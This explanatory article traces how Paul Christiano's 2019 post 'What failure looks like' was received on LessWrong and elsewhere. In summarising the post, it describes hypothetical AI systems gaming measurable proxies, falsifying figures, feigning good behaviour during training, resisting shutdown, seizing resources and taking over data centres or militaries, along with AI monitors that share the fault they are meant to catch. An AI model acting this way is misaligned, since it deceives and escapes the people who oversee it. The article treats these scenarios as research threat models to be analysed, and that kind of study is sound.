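# Delayed recognition of early gradual-failure stories of AI catastrophe

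## What is a gradual-failure story, and what would count as late recognition?

In a gradual-failure story of catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI), people lose control step by step as companies, governments and individuals hand more of their decisions to AI systems, and no single decisive takeover marks the start. Most accounts of AI catastrophe instead describe a sudden takeover, in which a very capable system escapes its makers' control and quickly overpowers everyone else. The best-known early gradual-failure story is Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* ("the 2019 post"). Christiano, an AI safety researcher, published it on 17 March 2019 on the discussion site LessWrong and on the Alignment Forum, a companion site for specialists.

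Six years later, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) named one kind of gradual failure, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces the human participation these depend on. A research programme has grown up under that name, and people who write about it often trace it back to Christiano. *A gradual disempowerment reading list* (Collins, 2026) puts Christiano's 2019 post first and calls it "a precursor to the gradual disempowerment thesis".

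LessWrong's users had honoured Christiano's post by 2021, although this chronology suggests that the idea went unnoticed for six years. The site holds a yearly vote on older posts. The *2019 Review* (2021), which its moderators Ray and habryka wrote up, ranks the post first out of 116, based on the votes of the site's more established users. Those readers had probably not overlooked it, so any claim of late recognition has to specify who recognised what, and when.

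### Sudden takeover and gradual loss of control

Christiano begins with the picture he wants to replace, in which a malicious system surprises its creators and soon gains a decisive advantage over the rest of humanity. Kulveit and colleagues contrast their scenario with much the same picture, except that the system may first deceive people for a period. Such a story has a culprit and a moment when things went wrong.

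Gradual stories usually lack both, at least in their early stages. In Kulveit and colleagues' version, firms that insist on close human oversight lose ground to firms that don't, and states face similar pressure from rival states. Each step can look sensible to the people who take it. Humanity may end up permanently unable to command resources or influence outcomes, even if the AI systems never coordinate or try to seize power.

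"Gradual" describes how the catastrophe develops, but the end may still come abruptly. The second half of the 2019 post leads to a rapid cascade of failures. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a taxonomy of AI dangers, has a category of "gradual loss of control" in which small disruptions weaken society until a critical event sets off the catastrophe. The process also need not take decades. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger on AI, points out in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that it is gradual only compared with the standard scenario and might not take many years.

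An AI system is *aligned*, in the narrow sense, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. Kulveit and colleagues use the word more broadly, for the degree to which any system satisfies what humans want, and they apply it to economies and states as well as machines. This difference affects how closely the two works are related, because Christiano presents his failures as the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment", meaning alignment in the narrow sense, whereas Kulveit and colleagues hold that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough.

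A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure. For example, reported crime is a proxy for actual crime. Police can lower reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them. Christiano worries that machine learning makes it much easier to pursue proxies than the goals they stand for.

*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. A fast takeoff leaves society little time to react, while a slow one gives it years, though perhaps only a few. The 2019 post assumes that society has deployed AI fairly widely before things go wrong, and Christiano concedes that this becomes less likely the faster takeoff is. If takeoff were fast enough, he expects the same basic problems to occur inside a single AI laboratory. Readers' opinions of the story will therefore depend partly on how fast they expect progress to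 be, and the post's reputation could change because expectations about takeoff shifted, even if nobody found a new merit or flaw in the argument.

### How the forums register esteem

Much of the early discussion of gradual failure took place on forums rather than in academic journals, so citations capture only part of it. LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 as a community blog on human rationality, has its own ways of showing what its users value, including votes. The same team runs the Alignment Forum, whose posts automatically appear on LessWrong with two scores. The EA Forum has a similar voting system and serves the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence and reason to do the most good.

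The most visible signal is karma, the score a post or comment gets from readers' votes. In its user guide, LessWrong asks people to vote up what they want to see more of, which is a looser test than agreement or importance. Users with more karma also have stronger votes. On the EA Forum, for example, a "strong" vote is worth 1 point from a newcomer, 6 points from a user with 1,000 karma and 16 points from users with the most karma, according to the forum's *Vote strength* page. A total therefore overstates how many people voted for a post. In September 2025 Christiano's post had 437 points on LessWrong and 106 on the Alignment Forum, with 55 comments.

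Those totals are good evidence that many readers, or a smaller number of influential ones, thought well of the post, but they don't show when. The 437 points could have come in the first month or gradually over six years. Karma is also unreliable for comparing posts from different years. *Revisiting the karma system*, a post on the EA Forum, complains that karma there has inflated substantially over time, which favors recent posts. If LessWrong has seen the same inflation, an old post with a middling score may have been more prominent in its day than the score suggests, and ranking posts by karma alone will tend to make older posts look neglected when they weren't.

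Each week the moderators curate about three posts that they consider especially well written, insightful or important, marking them with a star and emailing them to subscribers. They curated the 2019 post, so at least some of the people who ran the site rated it highly. Curation also brings extra readers. By January 2025 the mailing list had over 30,000 subscribers, and typically more than half of them opened the email, though the figures for 2019 may have been quite different. But the moderators curate about 150 posts a year, so curation alone does not make a post a classic.

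Inbound links, meaning links to a post from later posts and comments, are the forums' closest equivalent to citations. Because they are dated, they are the most useful of these signals for judging whether recognition came late. A raw count needs care, however, as the list that GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, gives below the 2019 post shows. The first item is a November 2024 fundraising appeal for the organisation behind LessWrong. The list also includes course syllabuses and annual literature surveys, and a work that its author posted on both LessWrong and the EA Forum can appear twice, as the survey of AI alignment literature for 2019 does. A link may come from an admirer, a critic or someone compiling a bibliography. Academic papers are missing unless somebody also posted them on a forum.

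### The Annual Review

LessWrong's organisers set up the Annual Review to find out which posts still seem valuable after the first excitement has passed. Users nominate posts that are at least a year old, review them, and then vote. Each voter has 500 points, and stronger votes use disproportionately more of them. A vote of strength *n* for or against a post takes *n*(*n* + 1)/2 points. The *2018 Review* (2020), which reports the first of these votes, includes an extreme case in which one user put 465 points into a vote of −30 against a single post.

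Few people take part in the Review. In that first one, 59 of 430 eligible users voted, and the typical post received 17 votes. The organisers estimated that two or three people with moderately strong views could move a post about ten places, but thought posts at the very top were very unlikely to have ended up much lower. The following year 88 users voted, 61 of whom had at least 1,000 karma. The moderators gave those 61 users' votes more weight when choosing posts for a printed collection, and the ranking with Christiano in first place is theirs. It is probably quite reliable evidence of what several dozen committed users thought, but shows little about the views of the site's many occasional readers.

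The Review's organisers believe it adds something to karma, because they saw little correlation between the two in either year. For the 2018 posts, a commenter calculated a correlation of 0.355 between karma and the Review vote, which means that karma accounts for about 13% of the variation in the results. Other commenters noticed that the relationship looked reasonable up to about 150 karma and then weakened. One suggested that popular posts collect further votes because they are already popular. This evidence is weak, as the same commenter said, but it favours the Review over karma as a measure of considered opinion.

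The Review does not measure a post's content alone, however. The commenter who calculated the correlation found that it rises to 0.425 when one post is removed, and said voters had marked that post down heavily because of who wrote it. A good reputation can presumably help a post, and Christiano had one, since his earlier post on fast takeoff had come fourth in the 2018 Review. The 2019 results appeared in February 2021, less than two years after Christiano published the post, so they can establish that it was esteemed early on but not how it was regarded later.

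### What would count as late

Delayed recognition, as the term is used here, means low notice for years after publication and then a rise that outpaces the growth of the field. (Researchers who study citations call papers with a history of this kind "sleeping beauties".)

"Low" is most naturally judged against other posts of the same year on similar subjects. The final condition is easy to overlook. Suppose 100 posts about AI risk appear in one year and five of them link to a certain essay, then some years later 1,000 posts appear and 50 link to it. The essay now receives ten times as many links, but its share is still 5 per cent, so the increase reflects more people writing rather than a rediscovery of the essay. Interest in AI has grown so much that almost any respectable early text will show a rising count, and only a rising share would suggest that its standing had changed.

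A text might also attract attention early, fade, and then return to favour. Such a revival needs a different explanation from delayed recognition, because the first readers did not overlook the text. For the LessWrong users who voted in the Review, revival or steady esteem looks more plausible from the outset than delay.

### Whose recognition, and of what

The answer may be different for audiences other than those voters. Academic authors show recognition mainly through citations. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) cites Christiano in a list of earlier writers that includes Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell. The post had therefore appeared in the more scholarly literature at least two years before the 2025 paper, although a place in a list is weak recognition. Kulveit and colleagues cite the post twice, once for the point that AI labour may become too fast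 and complex for people to oversee, and once in a survey of related work, as one of several forerunners.

Funders and policy bodies are another audience, and their recognition can appear in grants, calls for proposals and official reports, which karma does not measure. At least one funder knew of the post early. The forum's list of inbound links includes a round of grant recommendations from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, dated October 2019, and a February 2025 statement on the technical safety research that Open Philanthropy, a much larger grantmaker, wanted to support. A link in such a document shows awareness of the post but does not establish whether its argument led to any funding.

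Recognition may go to the whole post or to only one half of it. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the EA Forum, starts from the 2019 post and treats the 2025 paper as "further grounding" for the post's prediction. Other writers draw on one half. Part I concerns a society optimised for what is easy to measure, and Christiano calls its outcome "going out with a whimper"; Part II concerns AI systems that seek influence. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), names only the "whimper" as a counterpart to one version of the newer threat. Collins also summarises the post by its whimper. Carlsmith's subject, AI that seeks power, is closer to Part II. Two citations of the same post may therefore credit it with different ideas, and one half could gain recognition without the other.

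Finally, an idea can spread without its source, so gradual failure could become a familiar topic among philosophers while Christiano's 2019 post remained largely unknown to them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), a philosopher's critique of gradual scenarios, describes them as "a new class" that has emerged recently, and the examples it uses to introduce the gradual disempowerment hypothesis all date from 2025. A reader who learned of the subject from that introduction would think it about a year old. Christiano himself noted that none of the concerns in his post were novel, and Kulveit and colleagues find a slow "whimper" in a paper that Bostrom published in 2002.

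## What does the 2019 post "What failure looks like" argue?

Both halves of *What failure looks like* start from how machine learning works. In a comment on the post, Christiano described it as trying many things and doing more of what works, or considering many options and choosing the one that a model predicts will work. Either way, someone has to supply a score that defines what "works". In Part I, the scores measure the wrong thing. In Part II, some AI systems score well to serve their own goals and stop behaving well when they no longer need to.

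### Part I: getting what we can measure

Christiano begins *What failure looks like* with the example of a voter, Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and see which ones work, or build a model of his behaviour and use it to find what would get him to do so. Helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice is harder, because the answer depends on what kind of society he wants and whether Alice would help create it, and nobody can check that quickly. Trial and error works for persuasion because every attempt has a clear result, but it can't replace understanding when the result is years away or hard to measure.

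Institutions already favour goals that are easy to measure, and Christiano expects machine learning to strengthen this tendency because it can test a huge number of strategies against any score people give it. In replies to Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, under *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, he added that firms, governments and individuals with easily measured objectives outcompete others and so control a growing share of resources.

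Christiano gives only the beginning and the end of the reported-crime example, but his general account suggests what would happen in between.

Suppose a city asks an AI system to reduce reported crime. At first the system may reduce actual crime too, for example by sending patrols to places where burglaries are likely. But any other way of lowering the number would meet the goal equally well. Donald Hobson, who commented on *What failure looks like*, imagined a system that makes the crime report forms longer. He thought people would soon notice, and Christiano also expects people to cope for a while by improving their proxies and banning particular abuses. The city might shorten the forms and start asking residents how safe they feel.

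The survey is also a proxy, because the system can improve the results by making residents safer or by making them *feel* safer. The city has so far ruled out only the tricks its officials could recognise, so those that remain will tend to be harder to spot. Christiano expects law enforcement to end up creating a false sense of security, hiding its failures, suppressing complaints, and coercing and manipulating citizens.

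Eventually the officials can no longer work out which figures to trust, so they give that job to a second AI system. To judge that system, they again need something measurable, such as the number of problems it finds. In Christiano's terms, repairing the proxies has become too difficult for human reasoning and needs its own trial and error. That process still aims at an easily measured objective, though perhaps over a longer period.

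Finally, suppose a new mayor wants to abandon the arrangement. Reported crime would probably rise, so any strategy that frustrates the mayor would improve the police system's score. Systems that run companies or draft legislation may also score better if the reform fails. Christiano attributes this resistance to the combined effect of millions of optimisers with simple goals, which don't need to conspire. Human officials may also resist. Sam Clarke's *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020) describes a police chief who sees that a measure has perverse results but can't easily act, because a rise in reported crime would damage the chief's career.

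Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a while, and intellectuals would disagree about whether the new situation was good or bad. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals economically and militarily. Investors would try to use their profits to change the world, while their advisers manipulated them into believing that they had succeeded. In a December 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, Christiano described a similar default picture, in which a person who is very rich on paper gives instructions to subordinates, but nothing ever seems to happen and the person can't find out whom to hold accountable.

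In the same interview, Christiano explained more clearly why repairs would fail. He asked Filan to imagine an employee who cares only about good performance reviews. If the employee deceives the employer in a weekly review, the employer can start considering results over the following month, and later over the following years. Each extension fixes every problem the employer has seen so far. The remaining problems take longer to come to light than any the employer has experienced, or they prevent the employer from ever finding out. This makes Part I more believable because it explains why sensible people might keep relying on an inadequate repair, which would have an excellent record until the first irreversible failure.

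### Part II: systems that seek influence

In machine learning, a *policy* is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation. Training searches through a vast number of policies and keeps those that score well. Christiano argues in *What failure looks like* that once the search includes policies that understand the world in detail, some of them may seek influence. These policies would also score well, because performing well in training is a good way to gain influence.

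Four years later, a reader, Erich Grunewald, found this circular, since training rewards progress towards the training objective, not influence. Christiano replied in the comments on *What failure looks like* by describing a competent policy that wants paperclips in the very long run. The policy could reason that it should get a low *loss* (the error score that training tries to reduce) in order to have paperclips later. It would then do so, and training could select it. This could happen even if the designers never rewarded paperclips or influence, as long as they chose among policies by performance and couldn't see why each one performed well.

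Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such policies. He worries that it could be often, because many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the intended goal is a narrower target. He is partly reassured that training modifies successful policies gradually, so a system might already be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. But he expects systems to reach that level eventually, and if their understanding of the goal is still imperfect by then, slightly more influence-seeking would improve their score as much as a slightly better understanding would. He concludes that influence-seeking is "very plausible" by default. He also thinks it is possible, though less likely, that influence-seeking would appear almost every time even if developers made a concerted effort to prevent it.

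Testing doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse. If developers give more power to systems that seem nice and straightforward, then seeming that way becomes the best strategy for an influence-seeker. Christiano calls attempts to suppress influence-seeking "immune systems", and they work only while the suppressor understands more than the influence-seeker. When AI systems become more sophisticated than people, people will have to automate the suppression. The systems that do this will come out of the same kind of training, so some of them may seek influence themselves.

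For a long time the results would look good. Influence-seeking systems would earn money for their owners, give reasonable policy advice and try to help people feel happy. Now and then one would fail badly. An automated company might disappear with the money, or a law enforcement system might seize resources and resist officials' attempts to shut it down. People would understand the danger in general terms but struggle to judge its size, and precautions could be expensive. Christiano adds that if people deal well with small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to act.

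The danger becomes acute once society could no longer recover from a *correlated automation failure*, in which many automated systems fail together. An influence-seeking system that once did best by cooperating with existing institutions may then do better by positioning itself to hold influence after a catastrophe. Christiano expects a war, a natural disaster, a serious cyberattack or some other shock to trigger the catastrophe. A few systems misbehave in response, which makes the disturbance larger and pushes other systems into conditions unlike those of their training, where they start to fail too. Frightened people make further mistakes. Afterwards humanity is left with powerful influence-seeking systems that it probably can't remove.

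He also describes a version without any obvious catastrophe. As armies and bureaucracies automate, their leaders may find that they have authority only in name. A general might give an order and find that nothing happens, and attempts to respond might fail for the same reason.

### How the two parts connect

Part I describes the world in which Part II takes place. As people depend more on systems they can't understand, influence-seeking systems have more opportunities and become harder to do without. Christiano expects influence-seeking to cause a "rapid phase transition" from the world of Part I to a much worse one in which humans lose control completely.

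Christiano also says in *What failure looks like* that no clear line separates the two kinds of failure, and an outside observer would have trouble telling them apart. For example, a police system that suppresses complaints may be pursuing a bad proxy, or it may be using the proxy as cover for something else.

In a later interview with Filan, he described how one could turn into the other. He imagined an AI system that manages warehouse logistics and cares only about the figures that reach the data centre where its developers train it. The system falsifies the figures, someone notices, and the incident goes into the training data as an example of bad behaviour. The system could learn to leave the figures alone and concentrate on logistics, or it could learn that if it falsifies them, it must make sure nobody can ever record that it did. Both lessons fit the evidence, and the second leads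 towards seizing permanent control of the data centre.

Christiano compared this with a system that has an unrelated long-term aim, such as making paperclips, and behaves well only so that training will preserve it. He called the second possibility "radically more speculative", although he thought both would lead to basically the same place. In an undated workshop talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he called the same two routes *reward hacking* and *deceptive alignment*. Reward hacking begins with a bad proxy, as in Part I, and deceptive alignment resembles the influence-seeking of Part II. In the talk, both end in takeover, by which he means the total disempowerment of humanity.

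### How gradual is the story?

Part I ends with humanity spreading through the stars while its present values are only one force among many, which suggests a very long decline. Carl Shulman, who researches risks from AI, objected in the comments on the post that Christiano's wording systematically misleads readers. He said it gives the impression that no robot armies seize control of the world, and that a press article had already made this mistake. He thought systems with bad proxies or a tendency to seek influence would end up controlling military force, and that humanity could not then fight back even if it united.

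Christiano largely agreed about Part II. He had meant military control to be a central example of "influence", and he accepted that phrases such as "lots of obvious destruction" were an understatement. But he didn't want to centre the story on armies. He thought humanity would probably fail before machines could defeat it in open war, and that a story about such a war might make political unity look like a solution when it would only delay the failure.

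They disagreed more about Part I. Christiano thought developers could probably build systems that really avoid killing people, for example by training them to take actions whose predicted results look acceptable on video. Shulman reminded him that Christiano had written elsewhere about AI systems tampering with the cameras. Christiano answered that most plausible ways of tampering would involve intermediate steps that a weaker AI could recognise. The deeper disagreement may be about how hard alignment is. Someone who expects alignment to go badly will picture cruder failures than Christiano did. He expected people to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe in the median case, so he thought the most realistic failures were near misses, in which the systems behave acceptably by obvious standards for a long time.

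Christiano conceded that "Part I is misleading" about timing. He had described the period in which people could still have prevented disaster, but that period might look very brief to an onlooke​r. If there is a Dyson sphere (a structure that collects the energy of a whole star) in 2050, he wrote, it isn't clear that anyone cares what happened in 2048 and 2049. He called the sentence about the stars the most misleading. He expected a robot takeover to follow soon after the events of Part I, perhaps within about a year, depending on how early alignment went wrong.

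Shulman doubted that the world of Part I would last even that long. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, he expected them to use it at once to build better-aligned AI and undo much of the damage. If they had already lost the power to reverse things, he expected them to lose nearly everything. Another commenter, SoerenMind, replied that partly aligned systems might aim at the wrong thing when people asked them to solve alignment, in which case a state between these two outcomes could persist. Christiano didn't respond to this point in the thread.

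His later estimates of the speed are consistent with the concession. He told Filan that AI would probably go from doubling human productivity to making human labour obsolete in one to five years. He still expected the world to "gradually drift off the rails" in that time, meaning that people would understand less and less of what was going on. The story is therefore gradual because people lose control in many small steps, which could all happen within a few years.

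### Old ideas in a new arrangement

The post accurately says that its ideas are not new. In an earlier interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Christiano worried about a world "increasingly optimized for things like making profits" or getting people to click on buttons. The user niplav thought Part I should have linked to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable when people make it a target. Christiano calls the "bang" of Part II an instance of *optimization daemons*, an existing term for unwanted goal-seeking processes that arise inside a system during a search for good performance.

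Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter on *What failure looks like*, compared Part II with Nick Bostrom's older account of a single AI that prepares covertly, turns on its makers and takes over. Christiano's systems also behave well until they have more to gain by stopping. The main difference is that his account involves many systems across the economy, in a world that has used AI for some time. Niplav complained that the post didn't make clear whether Christiano was summarising published work or ideas that people around him already took for granted. If people already took the ideas for granted, some readers may have known the argument well without having any particular reason to credit the post.

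### Objections and replies

In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Ngo questioned why influence-seeking systems would ever bring about a catastrophe. He argued that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose, so they have reason to police one another and strengthen the safeguards. He pointed out that the world might not recover if every national leader launched a coup at once, but that this doesn't make such an event likely.

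Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to the forum, suggested reasons the systems might act anyway. They might expect people eventually to coordinate and take their influence back. They could seize human property in the confusion, or people might hand them more power, hoping to end the crisis. They would not need an elaborate agreement, he argued, since many Chinese military commanders became warlords in the same period without one. Ngo replied that the outcome depends on whether enough systems can coordinate against the others. He thought coordination would be difficult if each system had about as much power as a company, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. Wei Dai added that the systems might leave people alone only because they expected to inherit most of the universe regardless, which he considered almost as bad.

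Ngo said that he was mostly questioning whether things would turn out badly *in this way*, and his objection is stronger against the sudden ending than against the general worry about losing control. Christiano's later talk somewhat weakens the objection. He expects AI systems to do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, and he notes that optimistic stories also depend on this. Such monitoring helps if most of the systems doing it are trustworthy, but it offers little protection if they share the fault they are looking for.

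Ngo later returned to the post hoping to quote its examples of influence-seeking systems, but found it "all very vague". He couldn't tell from the passage on cascading failures what the systems would be doing or which shocks society could survive. He asked whether AI would need to control armies or basic infrastructure, and how well the systems would have to cooperate. He lowered his confidence in the scenario, and nobody in the thread replied. The criticism seems fair. Christiano had written that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely, which is a good reason not to insist on details, but readers need some to judge whether the mechanism would work. In a later interview, Christiano said more about the systems' motives than about the infrastructure they would need to control.

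Wei Dai objected that AI could go wrong in too many ways for one story to cover. His alternatives included AI-powered propaganda that drives everyone effectively insane and an economy whose AI-run companies merge until one system controls everything. Christiano replied that some of these, such as the merging companies, would worsen the risks he had described, and that others were separate from intent alignment. He had limited his claim to failures of intent alignment, but Wei Dai missed that condition on his first reading, partly because of a formatting fault on GreaterWrong. Christiano also wanted to show failure under something close to business as usual, so that people could separate doubts about whether any risk exists from doubts about war or very fast progress. Wei Dai still worried that a vivid story about one risk would stick in readers' minds and make them think it was the main or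 only one, and he got no answer on this point.

Tobias Baumann, another commenter, argued that organisations have always pursued what is easy to measure and companies have always sought influence, yet people usually keep the harm within limits. He saw no reason why advanced AI should make this worse, since a generally intelligent system ought to be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano agreed that AI doesn't have to favour measurable goals. He was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong with machine learning as it existed, and he suspected that overcoming this limitation would in some sense mean solving alignment. Much of the argument for Part I therefore depends on developers not learning to train systems directly on goals that are hard to measure.

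Zvi Mowshowitz drew the opposite conclusion from the same resemblance to ordinary life, and asked whether Christiano was just describing current events. Both reactions are understandable, because the failure in Part I differs from familiar problems in degree. People can catch a police force that manipulates its figures, as long as they still understand policing better than whatever is manipulating the figures.

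Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, questioned that condition. He expected people to solve the problems of Part I by default, because AI could make human reasoning stronger too. Christiano didn't reply to him in the thread, but he answered a similar point from Ngo under *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*. He agreed that AI should improve humanity's ability to steer its future in many ways. But human reasoning is now almost the only thing that steers the future, and he thought it would lose out over time to inhuman reasoning that can also steer it. People could therefore benefit enormously from AI and still lose control. Shah's hope depends on whether people with AI assistance can keep pace with AI systems that work without them, and neither he nor Christiano offered much evidence about that.

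### Does Part I stand on its own?

Some early readers took Part I to be about limited tools. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a LessWrong post, summarises it as a story in which special-purpose AI pushes measurable goals past the point where they match what people want. Ngo put a similar interpretation to Christiano in his post, and Christiano rejected it. He replied that he was talking about agents if "agentic" covers any machinery that can steer the future, and he agreed that reasoning without this ability isn't a concern.

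Another gap Clarke found is that Part I doesn't have AI directly causing human extinction, so it describes an existential catastrophe only if humanity gets stuck in the bad outcome. Clarke proposed five reasons why it might. Anyone who gives up the AI systems loses out to competitors, people who profit from the systems resist regulation, and the situation is too ambiguous for people to agree. Society may also become unable to function without the systems, and the systems themselves may oppose attempts to take back control. Clarke thought competition, lobbying and ambiguity would explain a long delay, but needed dependence and opposition to explain why the loss would be permanent. Shah also regarded those two as the main reasons to expect a permanent loss. Clarke compared this to the colonisation of New Zealand, where individual Māori chiefs needed guns to compete with one another and at first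 gained from trade with the British, who eventually turned to manipulation, confiscation and conflict.

Christiano came to a similar view. A later comment under *What failure looks like* quotes him as regarding catastrophic versions of "you get what you measure" as a subset or framing of *misaligned power-seeking*, meaning attempts by AI systems to gain power for ends that people don't share. He thought power-seeking was the main way the problem would become permanent. In the police example, bad statistics would be a serious problem, but the city could reverse it unless the AI systems were able to prevent the city from replacing them.

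This doesn't make Part I redundant, because a system may seek power to protect its proxy, as the warehouse system does when it takes over the data centre. Christiano returned to this possibility in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). In that story, it is surprisingly easy to get a system to adopt the goal its designers trained it for, a problem known as *inner alignment*. Although society also copes better than he expects, the outcome is still worse than he expects. He described the story as the latest in a long series of gradually improving attempts.

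## How was the 2019 post received between 2019 and 2024?

Specialists noticed the 2019 post almost at once. Christiano published it on 17 March, and on 28 March Rohin Shah put it among the highlights of his alignment research newsletter. Vox, an American news site, had already run an article about it for general readers.

Shah listed the post as *More realistic tales of doom*, so a search for its present title will miss some early mentions. He summarised both parts but found Part II much more worrying. He expected people to solve Part I's problems by default, but he saw no clear way to avoid influence-seeking. He called Part II his most likely scenario for a catastrophe caused by a failure of technical AI safety.

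One reader of the newsletter complained that stories like these seem to work backwards from the assumption of doom, and compared them to websites that match historical events to passages in the Book of Revelation. Shah disagreed because he thought Part I started from the present, since machine learning already has an advantage over people at pursuing whatever is easy to measure. He added that Christiano had left out much of his reasoning because including it would have made the post far too long.

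### The Vox article

In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman quoted several passages from Dylan Matthews's article *AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier*. Matthews wrote that Part I of the post envisions human irrelevance but not exactly extinction. In his version of Part II, society breaks down because people rely on systems that fail. Very persuasive machines remain afterwards, and some people follow their advice.

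Shulman thought Matthews had misunderstood what Christiano meant by "influence". Matthews explained it as influence over other people, like the influence a startup founder needs with investors or a campaigner needs with members of Congress. Christiano had counted control of the military as influence. He agreed that the article was wrong and said his choice of word was probably misleading.

He also said Matthews was wrong to write that a system intent on expanding its influence would get worse at its assigned task, making a terrible failure more likely. Christiano's concern was that such systems would eventually come into conflict with people, who would be in trouble if the systems were much more capable.

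Christiano thought the article described Part I more accurately than Part II, and that Part I also suited its theme better because Part II "really is more like Terminator". He couldn't tell whether Matthews had chosen the theme because he misunderstood Part II, or had described Part II in a way that fitted the theme. Shah similarly recommended the article for its explanation of Part I but disagreed with how it characterised Part II. In his own summary, he specified that influence includes control over nuclear weapons. People who knew the post only from Vox would therefore have understood the slow decline fairly well but the takeover poorly.

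### First reactions on LessWrong

The moderator habryka curated *What failure looks like* and predicted in a comment that the post and its discussion would "function as a reference-work for quite a while". He said the discussion had helped clarify his own thinking.

Readers also gave high scores to Christiano's critics. In the top-rated comment, with 105 points, Wei Dai doubts that any single story could cover most of the risk. Judging by the rounded ages that LessWrong displays, 43 of the 55 comments date from about the first year. Forum discussions usually end quickly, so the later drop in comments is not evidence that the post was losing its reputation.

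Jan Kulveit, later the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, commented early and offered "reasons for some careful optimism" about both parts of the post. On Part I, he suggested that human values might be a combination of easily measured goals and complex models of the world, in which case proxies could represent what people really care about. On Part II, he thought influence-seeking might take more computation than straightforward behaviour, so developers could partly suppress it by making systems economise on computing. He said he didn't know whether either reason would hold for much more capable systems. Kulveit had therefore engaged with Christiano's argument about five years before his own paper appeared in 2025.

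In May 2025, *What failure looks like* had 434 points, the highest score of any LessWrong post from March 2019. The next highest, a guide to doing alignment research, had 278. *The Main Sources of AI Risk?*, a list of possible causes of catastrophe published four days after Christiano's post, may be a better comparison. It had 126 points. These totals include votes from later years, but *What failure looks like* gained only three points between May and September 2025, so most of its score probably predates the recent interest in gradual disempowerment.

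### What the reviewers praised

On 1 February 2021 LessWrong announced the results of its vote on the posts of 2019, and Christiano's post came first. According to the *2019 Review*, *Risks from Learned Optimization* came second. That series is about how a trained system can acquire goals of its own, which is close to the subject of Part II. Most of the other posts in the top 15, such as book reviews and essays on social norms, had little to do with AI, so Christiano's post had won against general writing as well as technical work.

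The posts from March 2019 show how loosely these results followed karma. *You Have About Five Words* came twelfth, while the alignment research guide, which had more karma, did not reach the top 15. Christiano's post came first by both measures.

A possible weakness of the vote is that many participants may not have felt able to judge alignment posts. In the discussion of the results, two voters said they had not voted on many of these posts, because they couldn't evaluate them well or because doing so would have taken too much effort. But another participant found that AI posts had received about as many non-zero votes as other posts, and that ranking the posts by average vote barely changed their order. It is therefore unlikely that a handful of specialists put the post in first place while everyone else abstained.

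Reviewers valued the post for different reasons. In his nomination of *What failure looks like*, Shah conceded that it was light on concrete details. He still found its stories much more compelling as descriptions of the future than the usual ones, because those usually describe what would happen if everyone ignored the problem. Zack M. Davis pointed out that readers of Eliezer Yudkowsky had long thought about a single AI that rapidly makes itself superintelligent in a world much like today's. Christiano had explained how similar dangers could arise in a slower takeoff, after AI had changed society. A reviewer called orthonormal considered the post essential in itself and as a contrast to the research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation most closely associated with Yudkowsky.

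The post was still gaining readers through recommendations in 2020. niplav, who reviewed it, had missed it when it came out and read it about half a year before his review, after seeing other people refer to it in several places, mostly as a newer and better alternative to stories of sudden takeover. He had since referred to it many times himself.

### The survey of August 2020

By then, some researchers regarded the two parts of the post as standard scenarios. In August 2020, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett sent a questionnaire to 135 people who worked on AI safety or governance, most of them at leading organisations such as MIRI and Open Philanthropy. They received 75 responses (56%) and published a shortened account of the results as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021).

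Respondents had to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and then estimate the probability of each of these scenarios:

- **Superintelligence:** a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world, as in Nick Bostrom's book of that name.
- **Part II of the 2019 post:** developers accidentally train several AI systems to seek influence, and the systems fail catastrophically once they are capable enough. Humans become extinct or permanently lose *all* influence over the future.
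- **Part I of the 2019 post:** AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose *some* influence over the future. Cases that also involve Superintelligence or Part II don't count.
- **War:** developments in AI worsen a war between humans, which causes the catastrophe.
- **Misuse:** someone deliberately uses AI in a way that causes the catastrophe, outside such a war.

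There was also an option for other scenarios. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett chose these five because they had been the most prominent in earlier discussions. Two of them came from one forum post that was only 17 months old. This is strong evidence of early recognition, and it doesn't depend on how anyone answered the questions. However, the choice was not entirely independent of the post's admirers. Clarke published his essay clarifying the post the following month, after about 70 hours of work, and both projects grew partly out of a summer fellowship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. But the other three scenarios, war, misuse and Bostrom's, were established concerns, and anyone designing a questionnaire for specialists would have had little reason to include two obscure ideas with them.

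The median probability for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the mean was between 15% and 18%. "Other scenarios" had a median of 20% and a mean of 25%. The researchers' shortened account does not give a separate figure for each scenario, so it is unclear which part of Christiano's post received a higher probability.

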